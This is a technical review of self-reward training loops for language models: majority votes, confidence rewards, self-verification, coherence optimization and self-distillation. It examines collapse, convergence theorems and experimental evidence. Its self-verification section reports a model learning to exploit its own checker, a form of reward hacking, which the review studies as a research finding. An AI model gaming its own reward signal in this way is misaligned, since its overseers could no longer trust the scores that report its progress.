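
Llama and OLMo models give a better idea of what a self-reward contributes, because random rewards often failed to help them. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, rewards based on correct answers raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score by 2.9 points, majority votes by 2.4 and self-certainty by 0.2. The vote therefore seems to provide useful information even where the training procedure does little by itself, though this result comes from one small model and 2.4 points is not a large gain. The evidence for self-certainty is much weaker, since most of its gains are on Qwen models.

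### A convergence theorem for majority votes

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the collapse as sharpening. Let p be the total probability of all responses that reach the majority answer to a prompt. If one round of training reaches the exact optimum, it multiplies the weight of each of these responses by e^(1/β), so

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^(1/β) each round. If β = 1 and p starts at 0.5, p is 0.73 after one round, 0.88 after two, 0.95 after three and 0.98 after four. Once p is close to one, each round leaves the other answers with about 37% of the probability they had before.

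In practice, training takes one step before recomputing the vote. If that step covers only a fraction η of the distance to the optimum, then once p is near one, each round multiplies the probability of the other answers by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), which is about 0.94 for η = 0.1. The theorem's rate of e^(−1/β) is therefore a best case. The main experiments used no KL penalty, so they have no β from which to calculate a rate.

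By the theorem, p converges to one if the majority answer never changes and every step makes real progress. The different derivations of the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, whereas repeated training on log-probability would concentrate probability on a single response. Other work from 2025 and 2026 gives convergence guarantees for training loops with different rewards.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. On one problem, the majority answer's probability rose from 12.7% to 39.4% in ten steps and to 99.8% in fifty. The majority answer did not change on any of the four problems.

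But under this theorem, accuracy should rise and level off, not collapse. Suppose the majority answer is right on four questions out of ten. If the model converges to its original majority answer on each question, its final accuracy is 40%. This matches the accuracy of the base model's majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of its single answers. For accuracy to fall almost to zero, the majority must change on questions where it was right, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

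TTRL's results violate the same assumption in the other direction. If the majority answers had stayed fixed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could at best have converged to the base model's majority-vote accuracy of 50.8%, but it reached 68.1%. (He et al. label this test AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, although the scores look more like those on the easier AMC.) Training on one question must have changed the answers to others.

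Their experiments on single problems show both effects. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. They also trained it on each of six problems where the highest-scoring response was usually wrong, and the model began to answer two unseen problems correctly. Those two were the ones whose answers had changed from wrong to right in the first test, so the model may already have been close to solving them.

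### Why small sets of problems are safer

He and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, using majority votes and 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on subsets of up to 128 problems and collapsed on those of 512 or more. In three repetitions, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. The threshold lies between 128 and 512 problems for this model and these settings, but there is no evidence that it would be the same for others.

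They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour only locally, while training on a large one changes its overall policy. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. GRPO may also contribute, because votes on a small set quickly become unanimous, and a unanimous group has zero advantage, so it causes no update. A study from October 2026 derives the effect of the number of problems from the weights that the problems share.

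Training on small sets of problems stayed stable even when the majority votes were wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems that the base model's majority answer got wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answers were all still wrong, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved. This again suggests that early gains don't depend much on whether the rewarded answers are right.

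For the same reason, they recommend majority-vote training on a small set of test questions. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without collapse. This adapts the model to a particular test, a less ambitious goal than the original one of replacing labels in large-scale training.

### Collapse as a measure of the base model

Models differ a lot in how long they can train on majority-vote rewards before failing. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning stayed stable throughout. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses whose majority-vote reward matches the reward based on the correct answer.

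Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the Model Collapse Step ranged from 14 to 195 steps, with settings chosen to speed up the collapse. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, and measuring it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running the full training on every model.

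Seven models from three families are a small sample, and the correlation may partly reflect differences between the families. He et al. also say the measure needs no correct answers, but their definition of reward accuracy uses them. Someone without labels would have to detect the collapse another way, for example by checking whether the vote reward has reached its maximum.

It is also unclear why some models train for longer than others before collapsing. Zhang and colleagues think that initial entropy matters most. They mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved under self-certainty training, while those at 0.44 or less barely did. But He and colleagues object that base models start with higher entropy and still collapse sooner. Both may be right, because high initial entropy gives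 a model more room for an early gain but is a poor guide to how long the gain will last. Model size is not a reliable guide either, since Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B.

### When the model checks its own arithmetic

He et al. contrast these rewards with self-verification. They use the Countdown task, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 5 + 7. Finding such an expression may take many attempts, but checking one is easy. The same model wrote an expression and then, under a different prompt, checked whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target, ending its check with "True" or "False".

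This led to higher accuracy than average log-probability did for both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less reliable as it learned to exploit its own checker, but they recovered while true accuracy kept rising. The instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from over 60% to over 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base version worked with only one.

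He and colleagues call this reward external because it rests on a calculation whose result doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The label would clearly fit if a calculator did the checking, but the model does the calculation itself, so the reward is a prompted self-score and can be wrong. Agreement between the model's verdicts and the true result settled only somewhat above 50%. The paper also mentions a scoring program that has access to the true result, but doesn't make its role fully clear. The program probably served only for comparison, since the model's rewards often disagreed with it.

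The experiment shows that a prompted self-score can outlast a confidence reward when checking is much easier than solving. It doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the task, because Countdown is among the easiest reasoning tasks to check. It also lacks a majority-vote run, which would have been a stronger comparison than average log-probability.

### Rewarding confidence more selectively

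Work in 2026 tried to keep confidence as the reward while making it harder to exploit. Lu and colleagues observed that a high average self-certainty can hide very uncertain tokens. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback, therefore compares responses at several levels of certainty:

1. It sorts the tokens of each response by self-certainty and averages them within ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least.
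2. A response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. It earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses, and otherwise 0.
4. Responses that are too short, below 550 tokens in one experiment, don't take part, and groups in which every reward is the same cause no update.

A response can no longer earn a high reward from a few extremely confident tokens alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the training batches fell by 4.1 points between the middle and the end of the run, compared with 43.9 for Intuitor and 7.8 for Vigor, another method from 2026, which scores responses by the size of the gradients they produce.

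Two simpler changes to Intuitor didn't prevent its collapse. Intuitor's validation accuracy peaked at 73.4% and later fell to zero. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most confident responses in each group raised the peak to 75.9%, but accuracy then fell to 6.1%. Randomly discarding 40% of the responses resulted in a final accuracy of 15.1%.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the new method's average over the 12 tests fell from 46.6% at its best checkpoint to 45.3% at the end of training. Its final GSM8K score was 83.6%, below the untrained model's 88.1%. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average didn't decline. These runs show a much slower loss of accuracy, but they are too short to show whether selective feedback prevents collapse or only delays it. The reward still depends entirely on the model's confidence, so a model that becomes uniformly confident in wrong answers would still receive it.

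## Theorems about repeated loops (2025–2026)

The 2024 theory of sharpening covers a single round with scores from the base model. Four papers published between July 2025 and February 2026 analyzed many rounds mathematically. Their results seem to conflict on how much the starting model matters. One paper concludes that a loop overcomes a poor start, while in the other three the outcome depends on the starting model, as it did in the experiments with confidence rewards.

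### Curves fitted to the solver-verifier gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a whole training run with two numbers in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of the model's ordinary responses. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the same average for responses the model selects. To select one, the model samples several responses, scores them with a grading prompt, discards those below a threshold and keeps the one with the highest log-probability per token. The self-reward therefore combines a prompted self-score with a logit-based one. Training makes the selected responses more probable.

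The gap G = U_s − U_v drives the improvement. In slightly simplified notation, the equations are

dU_s/dt = −p(G − g) and dU_v/dt = −q(G − g),

where t counts epochs (passes through the training prompts) and g is the gap at which improvement stops. The rate p is larger than q, so the solver catches up with the verifier. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves an equation for G alone, and its solution is exponential decay towards g. The solver's final uncertainty is then

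U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − [p/(p − q)] · (G(0) − g).

Suppose U_s starts at 60 and U_v at 40, with g = 5 and p = 3q. The solver ends at 60 − 1.5 × 15 = 37.5 and the verifier at 32.5. The solver ends below the verifier's starting level because the verifier also improves.

The subtraction is the only real step in the derivation. Sun and colleagues assume the equations and call their approach phenomenological, because nobody can yet derive such dynamics from the network itself. The evidence for the equations comes from curve fitting. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves fitted ten epochs of training with an R² above 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. But many curves that level off look exponential over ten points, and the fit was evaluated on the same epochs used to make it. Sun and colleagues suggest fitting the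 first few epochs to decide how long to train, which would be a harder test because the curves would have to predict later epochs.

The predicted ceiling limits confidence directly and accuracy only indirectly. U_s also falls when responses get shorter or the model collapses onto one answer. As long as G exceeds g, both uncertainties fall, so the equations describe an improving run the same way as one whose accuracy has started to drop.

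The formula also implies, oddly, that a solver can finish better by starting worse. If U_s starts at 70 instead of 60 and everything else stays the same, the solver ends at 32.5, which is better than before, because the larger gap pulls the verifier down further. This result depends on keeping the constants fixed, and they probably change with the starting point. Across three training stages of one small Llama-2 model, the fitted solver rate fell from 146 after basic fine-tuning to 16 after full post-training. The constants therefore need refitting for each model, and the ceiling can't be calculated from starting values alone.

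Sun and colleagues also use the equations to argue that a limited amount of outside data helps about equally no matter when it is added to the loop. When the outside data were responses from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, the timing changed Phi-4-mini's accuracy by less than a point. But for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, adding the data in the first epoch raised final accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 2.1 points in the eighth.

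### Whether a loop forgets a poor start

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a loop with log-probability as its only reward. In each round, the current model π_t writes two responses to each of n prompts. The next model minimises the pairwise loss from the 2024 theory, with π_t as both the scorer and the reference. The central quantity is

κ_t = E[1/π_t(y_t\*(x) | x)],

where y_t\*(x) is the current model's own most probable response. For the base model this is the coverage coefficient, and a value of 1 means complete certainty.

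One theorem gives a lower bound for a single update, similar to the 2024 bound. In the worst case, the updated model gives its own top response at most half the probability on a fraction of prompts of order √(κ₀ log|Π|/n), where n is the number of samples. If κ₀ log|Π| is 100, reducing this fraction to 10% takes on the order of 10,000 samples.

The main theorem covers T rounds. The fraction of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of order

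[1/(γδ√n)] · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Here γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability of any top response, across all prompts and rounds. The error shrinks as 1/√n. The starting model's quality enters through κ₀, in a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper concludes that the loop "robustly overcomes poor initialization".

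The proof depends on a recursion. The bound for a single round limits each κ by the square root of the one before:

κ_t ≤ M + K√κ_{t−1}.

Square roots shrink large numbers quickly. With M = 2 and K = 1, a κ of 10,000 falls to 102, 12, and 5.5 in three steps, then approaches 4.

This doesn't hold with the actual constants. M is 1 + 1/c, and c covers every round, including the start. If every top response has a probability of at least c at the start, κ₀ is at most 1/c. A κ₀ of 10,000 therefore makes M at least 10,001, and the recursion no longer implies any fall. In the final bound, √κ₀ is likewise at most 1/√c, so the term that vanishes was never larger than the term that stays, and removing the dependence on the start at most halves the bound. An earlier line of the proof is tighter and might show a fall in κ when n is large, but the theorem doesn't use it.

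The claim that confidence grows is still plausible, because it is true of the exact solution without sampling error, which raises the probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β in every round. Suppose the base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and β = 1:

| Round | κ | Accuracy if the first answer is correct | Accuracy if the second answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
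| 1 | 2.16 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the second answer is correct, the loop converges to giving the same wrong answer every time. Accuracy still rises slightly in the first round, because the correct answer gains more probability from the third answer than it loses to the first. The values of κ do not depend on which answer is correct, and neither does the theorem's bound, which refers only to the model's own top response.

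The effect of the base model's initial confidence therefore fades over the loop, but its most probable answer persists. This answer carries over because, as the proof first shows, the new model puts most of its probability on the previous model's top response. The proof then weakens this statement to cover the new model's own top response. Convergence to internal consistency therefore implies correctness only where the base model's most probable response was already correct.

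### Coherence between answers to different questions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, consider a different kind of consistency. They look for a set of answers to many questions that the model finds jointly probable. For questions 1 to S with answers a₁ to a_S, the coherence is

χ = Σ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where the model sees its earlier questions and answers when it predicts the next answer. The reward is again log-probability, but for the whole set of answers. Reversing its sign gives the number of bits needed to write the set down, using the model as the code, so the most coherent set is also the most compressible.

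In their example, a model predicts which sauce someone has with burgers and which with fries. It gives mayonnaise with both a probability of 0.3. Otherwise, burgers come with mustard or another sauce and fries with ketchup or another sauce, and each of these four combinations has a probability of 0.175. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 0.35 against 0.3. But mayonnaise with both is the most probable pair, and it takes 1.7 bits to describe, compared with 2.5 for any other.

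Listing every possible set of answers is infeasible, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard method that picks a question at random, samples a new answer to it given the current answers to the others, and repeats. The probability of each complete set converges to its original probability raised to a chosen power α and normalised. With α = 4, the probability of mayonnaise with both rises from 30% to 68%. This sharpens the joint distribution over answers without changing the weights.

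The proof is the usual detailed-balance argument for Gibbs sampling, which shows that each step is equally likely in both directions under the target distribution. It assumes that the joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the questions, which is only approximately true of language models. It also guarantees convergence only in the limit, and convergence can be very slow. For example, to get from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise with both, the sampler has to change one sauce at a time and pass through a combination to which the model assigns almost no probability. In the limit, the pretrained model determines the distribution of answers, and the initial answers have no effect.

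The paper relates three existing methods to this procedure, though not equally closely:

- **Debate** is Gibbs sampling with two items, the argument for a claim and the argument against it, each rewritten in response to the other. This holds if the sides take turns. If both rewrite at once, each replies to an argument that its opponent is already replacing, and the resulting pairs need not fit together. The result also covers only the arguments, and doesn't show that a judge would pick the right side.
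- **Bootstrapping** here means answering questions one after another with all the earlier answers in the prompt. Its distance from the target distribution is of order |α − 1| when α is near 1. But at α = 1 the target is the model's ordinary joint distribution, so the approximation is best where there is no sharpening.
- **Internal coherence maximization**, a method from 2025, predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. This is a related objective with a different optimum. Two answers that always occur together predict each other perfectly, even if the pair has a probability of only 0.01.

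Qiu and colleagues also prove an accuracy guarantee for a learner that has N correct labels and uses coherence to prevent overfitting. The guarantee is stronger when the model needs fewer bits to describe the correct answers. But for 1,000 questions at half a bit per correct answer, it gives no information about accuracy until N exceeds about 2,000, which is more labels than there are questions. A second theorem shows that the best reference model for a particular worst-case bound is the one closest to the distribution that generated the data, so Qiu and colleagues recommend a pretrained model. They caution that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice. Their result for the case closest to a self-reward loop, in which the learner optimises coherence without labels, depends on a conjecture.

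Their experiments suggest that coherence is informative but fallible. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered sets of 100 GSM8K questions, using its answers to some as context for the rest. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Runs peaked at 45.9% on average, so many had declined by the end. On held-out questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. In preliminary runs, the sampler sometimes collapsed onto answers with high coherence and low accuracy. The researchers reduced this by drawing half the samples with the original context.

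A systematic misunderstanding can also be coherent. If a model takes "log" to mean base 10 in questions where it means the natural logarithm, its answers will be consistent with one another but all wrong. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) relies on a similar premise, that internal consistency is a proxy for quality, and replaces the base model with a nearby model from a coherent set.

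### Loops with an outside check

In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using an external verifier to check answers. Each round, the model answers n questions and trains on the answers that pass. This is self-training without self-reward, but the theory shows how the starting model can matter even when the reward is always correct.

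With unlimited samples, a single round would give perfect accuracy, because the model would learn to reproduce only correct answers. With n samples, a model of accuracy V gets about nV correct answers to train on, and its error after training shrinks as one over the square root of that number. Leaving out two small corrections, the guarantee is

V_new ≥ 1 − a/√V,

where a grows with the size of the model class and shrinks as 1/√n. A more accurate model collects more training data, so its next update is better. The step from accuracy to data assumes that nearly every question has an acceptance rate of at least a fixed fraction of the average.

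With a = 0.2, a starting value of 0.10 gives guarantees of 0.37, 0.67, 0.76 and 0.77 over successive rounds, after which the guarantee levels off. A starting value of 0.04 gives a guarantee of zero after one round. The guarantee rises only if the starting value is between about 0.04 and 0.77. Using four times as many questions halves a and widens this range to between 0.01 and 0.89. These values only illustrate the shape of the bound. With 2,400 questions per round, a = 0.2 would require a model class small enough that about 70 bits could specify any member.

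In experiments, the same model could fail on one set of questions and improve greatly on another. The table shows percent accuracy before training and after three rounds. The second set contains easy questions from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated problems.

| Model | GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics, easy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3.0 → 2.7 | 18.9 → 36.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.1 → 5.6 | 37.0 → 54.4 |
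| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.4 → 13.6 | 55.9 → 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.1 → 20.2 | 74.0 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 → 43.8 | 97.9 → 96.7 |

The GSM8K scores are far below what these models normally achieve, so the setup must have restricted their answers. The pattern still fits the theory at the low end, where there are few correct answers to learn from. With 600 questions per round instead of 2,400, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues also count Qwen3-32B's decline on the easy questions as support, but this is weaker evidence because the theory doesn't predict a decline above the upper limit, only that improvement is no longer guaranteed.

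An easy-to-hard curriculum can bring a model into the range where it improves. Training on easy questions also raises accuracy on harder ones, so by the time the model reaches the hard questions, it solves enough of them to learn from. The proof assumes that the ratio of accuracies on neighbouring difficulty levels stays within a fixed range, so progress on one level translates into an acceptance rate on the next. Steps that are too large leave the model with too few correct answers after each step, while steps that are too small make the curriculum hardly different from a mixture of all levels.

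Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on ten types of DeepMind problem, after excluding types on which the curriculum made little difference. Moving completely from easy to medium to hard questions did worse than a constant mixture on four of the ten types. On nine types, the best schedule kept some questions from every level in each round. The largest gain over the constant mixture was 17 points, on a type of arithmetic problem.

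In a self-reward loop, a model can collect more training data each round while becoming less accurate. Suppose the model judges its own answers, accepting 40% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. From an accuracy of 50%, exact training on the accepted answers lowers accuracy to 33% and then to 20%, while the share of answers accepted rises from 60% to 67% and then to 72%. With the two acceptance rates swapped, accuracy would rise to 67% and then to 80%. The feedback loop in the theory therefore needs a judge that continues to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. In the theorem, the external verifier meets this condition.

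### What the starting model still decides

The finding by He and colleagues that some models collapse much sooner than others doesn't contradict the claim that confidence recovers from a poor start. A fully collapsed model is nearly certain of every answer, so its κ is close to 1, the best possible value. The four accounts also mean different things by the start, and in each of them some part of it remains:

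| Account | What fades over the rounds | What remains from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The excess gap between solver and verifier | Both starting uncertainties, which set the ceiling |
| *Why Self-Rewarding Works* | Low confidence | The base model's preferred answer to each prompt |
| Qiu and colleagues | The initial set of answers | The pretrained model's joint distribution over answers |
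| Liu and colleagues | Differences in accuracy between starts in the improving range | Whether the start is in that range |

In the exact log-probability loop, preferred answers never change, but in the experiments by He and colleagues some of them did, in both directions. The 2024 theory and the finite-sample theorems for log-probability and verified rewards all assume that the model class contains the ideal update and that training finds the best fit. A flexible enough network could then adjust its answer to one question without disturbing another. Real networks use the same weights for all questions, and none of the four accounts models the effect of this sharing.

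## Whether a prompted score and log-probability measure the same thing (2024–2026)

Huang and colleagues define sharpening broadly enough to include a model acting as judge, but their theorems and several later results about repeated loops cover only log-probability. These results would extend to loops with a prompted judge if the judge's scores ranked responses the way log-probability does. Papers from 2024 to 2026 address this condition either by expressing one kind of score in terms of the other or by measuring which responses judges score higher.

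### The condition for agreement

Let c be the statement "this answer is correct", and let P(c | x, y) be the probability that the model, acting as judge, gives to c after reading the prompt x and the response y. Suppose that this probability and π(y | x) both come from one joint distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a response when the prompt also includes c:

π(y | x, c) = π(y | x) · P(c | x, y) / P(c | x).

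The denominator is the same for every response. Adding c to the prompt therefore has the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the reward is log P(c | x, y) and β = 1. Sharpening with log-probability instead raises π to the power 1 + 1/β. The two results are equal only if

log P(c | x, y) = a · log π(y | x) + b,

where a = 1/β is positive and b doesn't depend on the response. This is a short derivation from Bayes' rule, not a published theorem. Best-of-N sampling needs less, because it uses only the ranking. It picks the same response under both scores if P(c | x, y) always rises with π(y | x).

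In the three-answer example, the base model gives the answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the judge scores them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.20, 0.24 and 0.06, and dividing by the sum gives new probabilities of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.12. The second answer now leads, whereas log-probability sharpening at β = 1 would have raised the first to 0.66. To match that result, the judge's scores would need the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, for example 0.80, 0.48 and 0.32.

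A loop can also use the score itself, rather than its logarithm, as the reward. The most probable answer then depends on the penalty weight β. With β = 1, the scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 lead to probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, so the first answer stays ahead. With β = 0.5, they lead to 0.38, 0.50 and 0.12, so the second answer moves ahead.

The condition holds exactly for an idealised model in which each response is only a final answer, exactly one answer is correct, and the model's sampling probabilities are also its estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct. A consistent judge then gives each answer a score of π(y | x), so a = 1 and b = 0. Such a model can't give three answers scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, because they add up to 1.5, which is more than 1. Those scores would make sense for essays, where several responses may be acceptable.

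Even this idealised model's prompted score and log-probability no longer agree when it writes out its reasoning, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't depend on which derivation led to it. In the earlier example with one derivation of 12 and thirty of 15, a consistent judge scores the derivation of 12 at 0.10 and each derivation of 15 at 0.60, while log-probability ranks the derivation of 12 above each derivation of 15. So an ideal judge of final answers would agree with a majority vote and not with log-probability.

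Some of the 2024 results still hold when a judge's score replaces log-probability, but with weaker guarantees. Best-of-N still finds the highest-scoring response once it has drawn enough samples. With log-probability, that response is by definition the most probable one. The response a judge scores highest can be much rarer. If its probability is 0.001, about 3,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. The adaptive version of the loop has no direct counterpart, because it stops based on how likely the best response must be, given the probabilities seen so far, and a judge's score doesn't provide that information. However, a coarse grading scale makes the search easier, since any response with full marks will do.

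### Why Bayes' rule may fail for a language model

A language model produces π(y | x), π(y | x, c) and P(c | x, y) from three different prompts. Next-token training doesn't force these probabilities to satisfy Bayes' rule, so the derivation above assumes something that may be false for a given model. We can test the assumption by checking whether log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x) − log P(c | x, y) is the same for every response to a prompt, as it should be.

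Suppose that adding the text c to the prompt changes the probabilities of the three answers from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The ratios of new to old are 0.90, 1.17 and 1.00, which rank the second answer highest and the first lowest. The judge's scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 also rank the second answer highest, but they rank the third lowest. The model's two prompted scores, one from its verdicts and one from the effect of a prompt on its probabilities, would therefore disagree about the worst answer. Probes, which estimate correctness from a network's internal activations, could give a third ranking.

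### Scoring with a pair of opposite prompts

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, built a self-reward out of the effect of a prompt. They compute the probability of a response twice, under a positive prompt p₊ that asks for an ethical, inoffensive response and under a negative prompt p₋ that asks for an unethical, toxic one. The score is

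s(y) = log π(y | p₊, x) − log π(y | p₋, x).

The subtraction cancels anything that makes a response likely under both prompts, such as common words or a short length. If Bayes' rule holds, s(y) is, up to a constant, the log-odds that the response came from the positive prompt rather than the negative one. The score is therefore both logit-based and prompted, but it isn't the log-probability that the sharpening theorems cover.

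In their justification, Liu, Bai and colleagues assume that, for a suitable pair of prompts, the chance that a token improves the response equals the chance that it "wins" under the positive prompt against the negative one. If both probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, each token's log-ratio equals the improvement in the response's true reward, and the improvements add up to the total. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and they acknowledge that the assumption may be too strong.

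They compared the score with written verdicts from the same models, in which a model reads two responses and picks the better one. The table shows how often each method agreed with GPT-4 and with people on safety questions. The existing pairs come from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and each self-written pair contains one response generated under each prompt.

| Method | Existing pairs: GPT-4 | Existing pairs: people | Self-written pairs: GPT-4 | Self-written pairs: people |
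|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, written verdict | 51.8% | 52.2% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, log-ratio | 53.8% | 51.0% | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, written verdict | 55.6% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 60.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, log-ratio | 54.4% | 53.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, written verdict | 64.8% | 62.3% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

On self-written pairs, the 7B model's verdicts were only slightly better than chance, while its log-ratios agreed with people almost 80% of the time. Two scores from one consistent joint distribution shouldn't differ this much. Part of the gap may come from the format. The prompt for the written verdict asked for the most helpful, honest and harmless response, and the small models may have struggled to choose between "A" and "B".

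The 79.4% also overstates how well the log-ratio detects quality. A response generated under the positive prompt tends to be more probable under that prompt than under the negative one, whatever its quality. On average, the score difference between the two responses in a pair equals the sum of two KL divergences, which can't be negative. The score therefore mostly reflects which prompt produced which response, and it matches human preferences when the positive prompt produces better responses. As a control, Liu, Bai and colleagues generated both responses under the same prompt. GPT-4's preferences still followed the score, so the score also contains some information about quality.

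The score was nearly useless on text from other sources. The paper's explanation is that such responses differ in many ways besides harmlessness. Interpreting the score as log-odds leads to the same conclusion, because the classifier estimates which of two prompts produced a response, and neither prompt produced these.

Training on these scores produced large gains on safety questions. GPT-4 preferred the trained 7B model to the original in 55% of comparisons and the original in 8%, with ties in the rest. The trained model also beat the original model with the positive prompt, by 47% to 18%, so training did more than reproduce the effect of that prompt. The score contributed only part of the gain, since the full method won 30% of comparisons and lost 17% against a version trained on the same contrasting pairs without the score.

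### Adding information that the model didn't produce

In 2026, several groups replaced the fixed pair of prompts with information about the particular question. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let a model answer a question and then show it feedback f, such as an error message from running its program. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recomputes the probability of each token in its old answer with the feedback in view, and the advantage of a token is

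A = log π(token | x, f, earlier tokens) − log π(token | x, earlier tokens).

Tokens that become less likely given the feedback get a negative advantage. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". Only a few tokens got a clearly negative advantage, and the model located the mistake without a corrected program. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in a response the same advantage. During training, the version of the model that is given the feedback acts as a teacher for the version that isn't. The update doesn't pass through the teacher, which could otherwise reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

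This method reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was another attempt that had succeeded, the new method averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. Most of that difference comes from one of the ten combinations of model and task, Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry, where the new method reached 80.0% and standard GRPO reached 56.7%. Over the other nine, the new method's advantage averages about one point, and GRPO did better on three.

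Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use an expert's demonstration in place of the feedback and derive the same log-ratio from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. If π_new is that optimum, solving its formula for the reward gives

r = β · [log π_new(y | x) − log π(y | x)] + constant.

The optimal model is unknown, so the method substitutes the current model with the demonstration d in its prompt. Up to scale, the reward becomes log π(y | x, d) − log π(y | x). This formula gives a higher reward to responses that d makes more likely, even if d is a wrong solution. The method therefore depends on the claim that the model with the demonstration is close to optimal.

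Shenfeld and colleagues tested that claim on a task in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to choose the correct call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples by itself and 100% with a demonstration, but the 100% is less impressive than it looks because each demonstration is an expert's response to the same question. The researchers read 50 of the model's responses and found valid reasoning in all of them. The model with demonstrations also stayed closer to the base model than a model with ordinary fine-tuning did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

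*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* is one of several papers that call such extra material privileged information. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines it as any signal available during training but not at test time. The term makes it clear where outside information enters:

| Method | What the extra prompt contains | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Bai and colleagues | A description of good or bad responses, the same for every question | Researchers |
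| Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages, or an attempt that succeeded | A program that checks answers |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | A demonstration for each question | Experts |

If self-reward means a score that comes from the model alone, only the contrasting prompts qualify, and even those contain a human description of what is good. The 2026 methods would become self-reward loops if the feedback were the model's own judgment of its answer.

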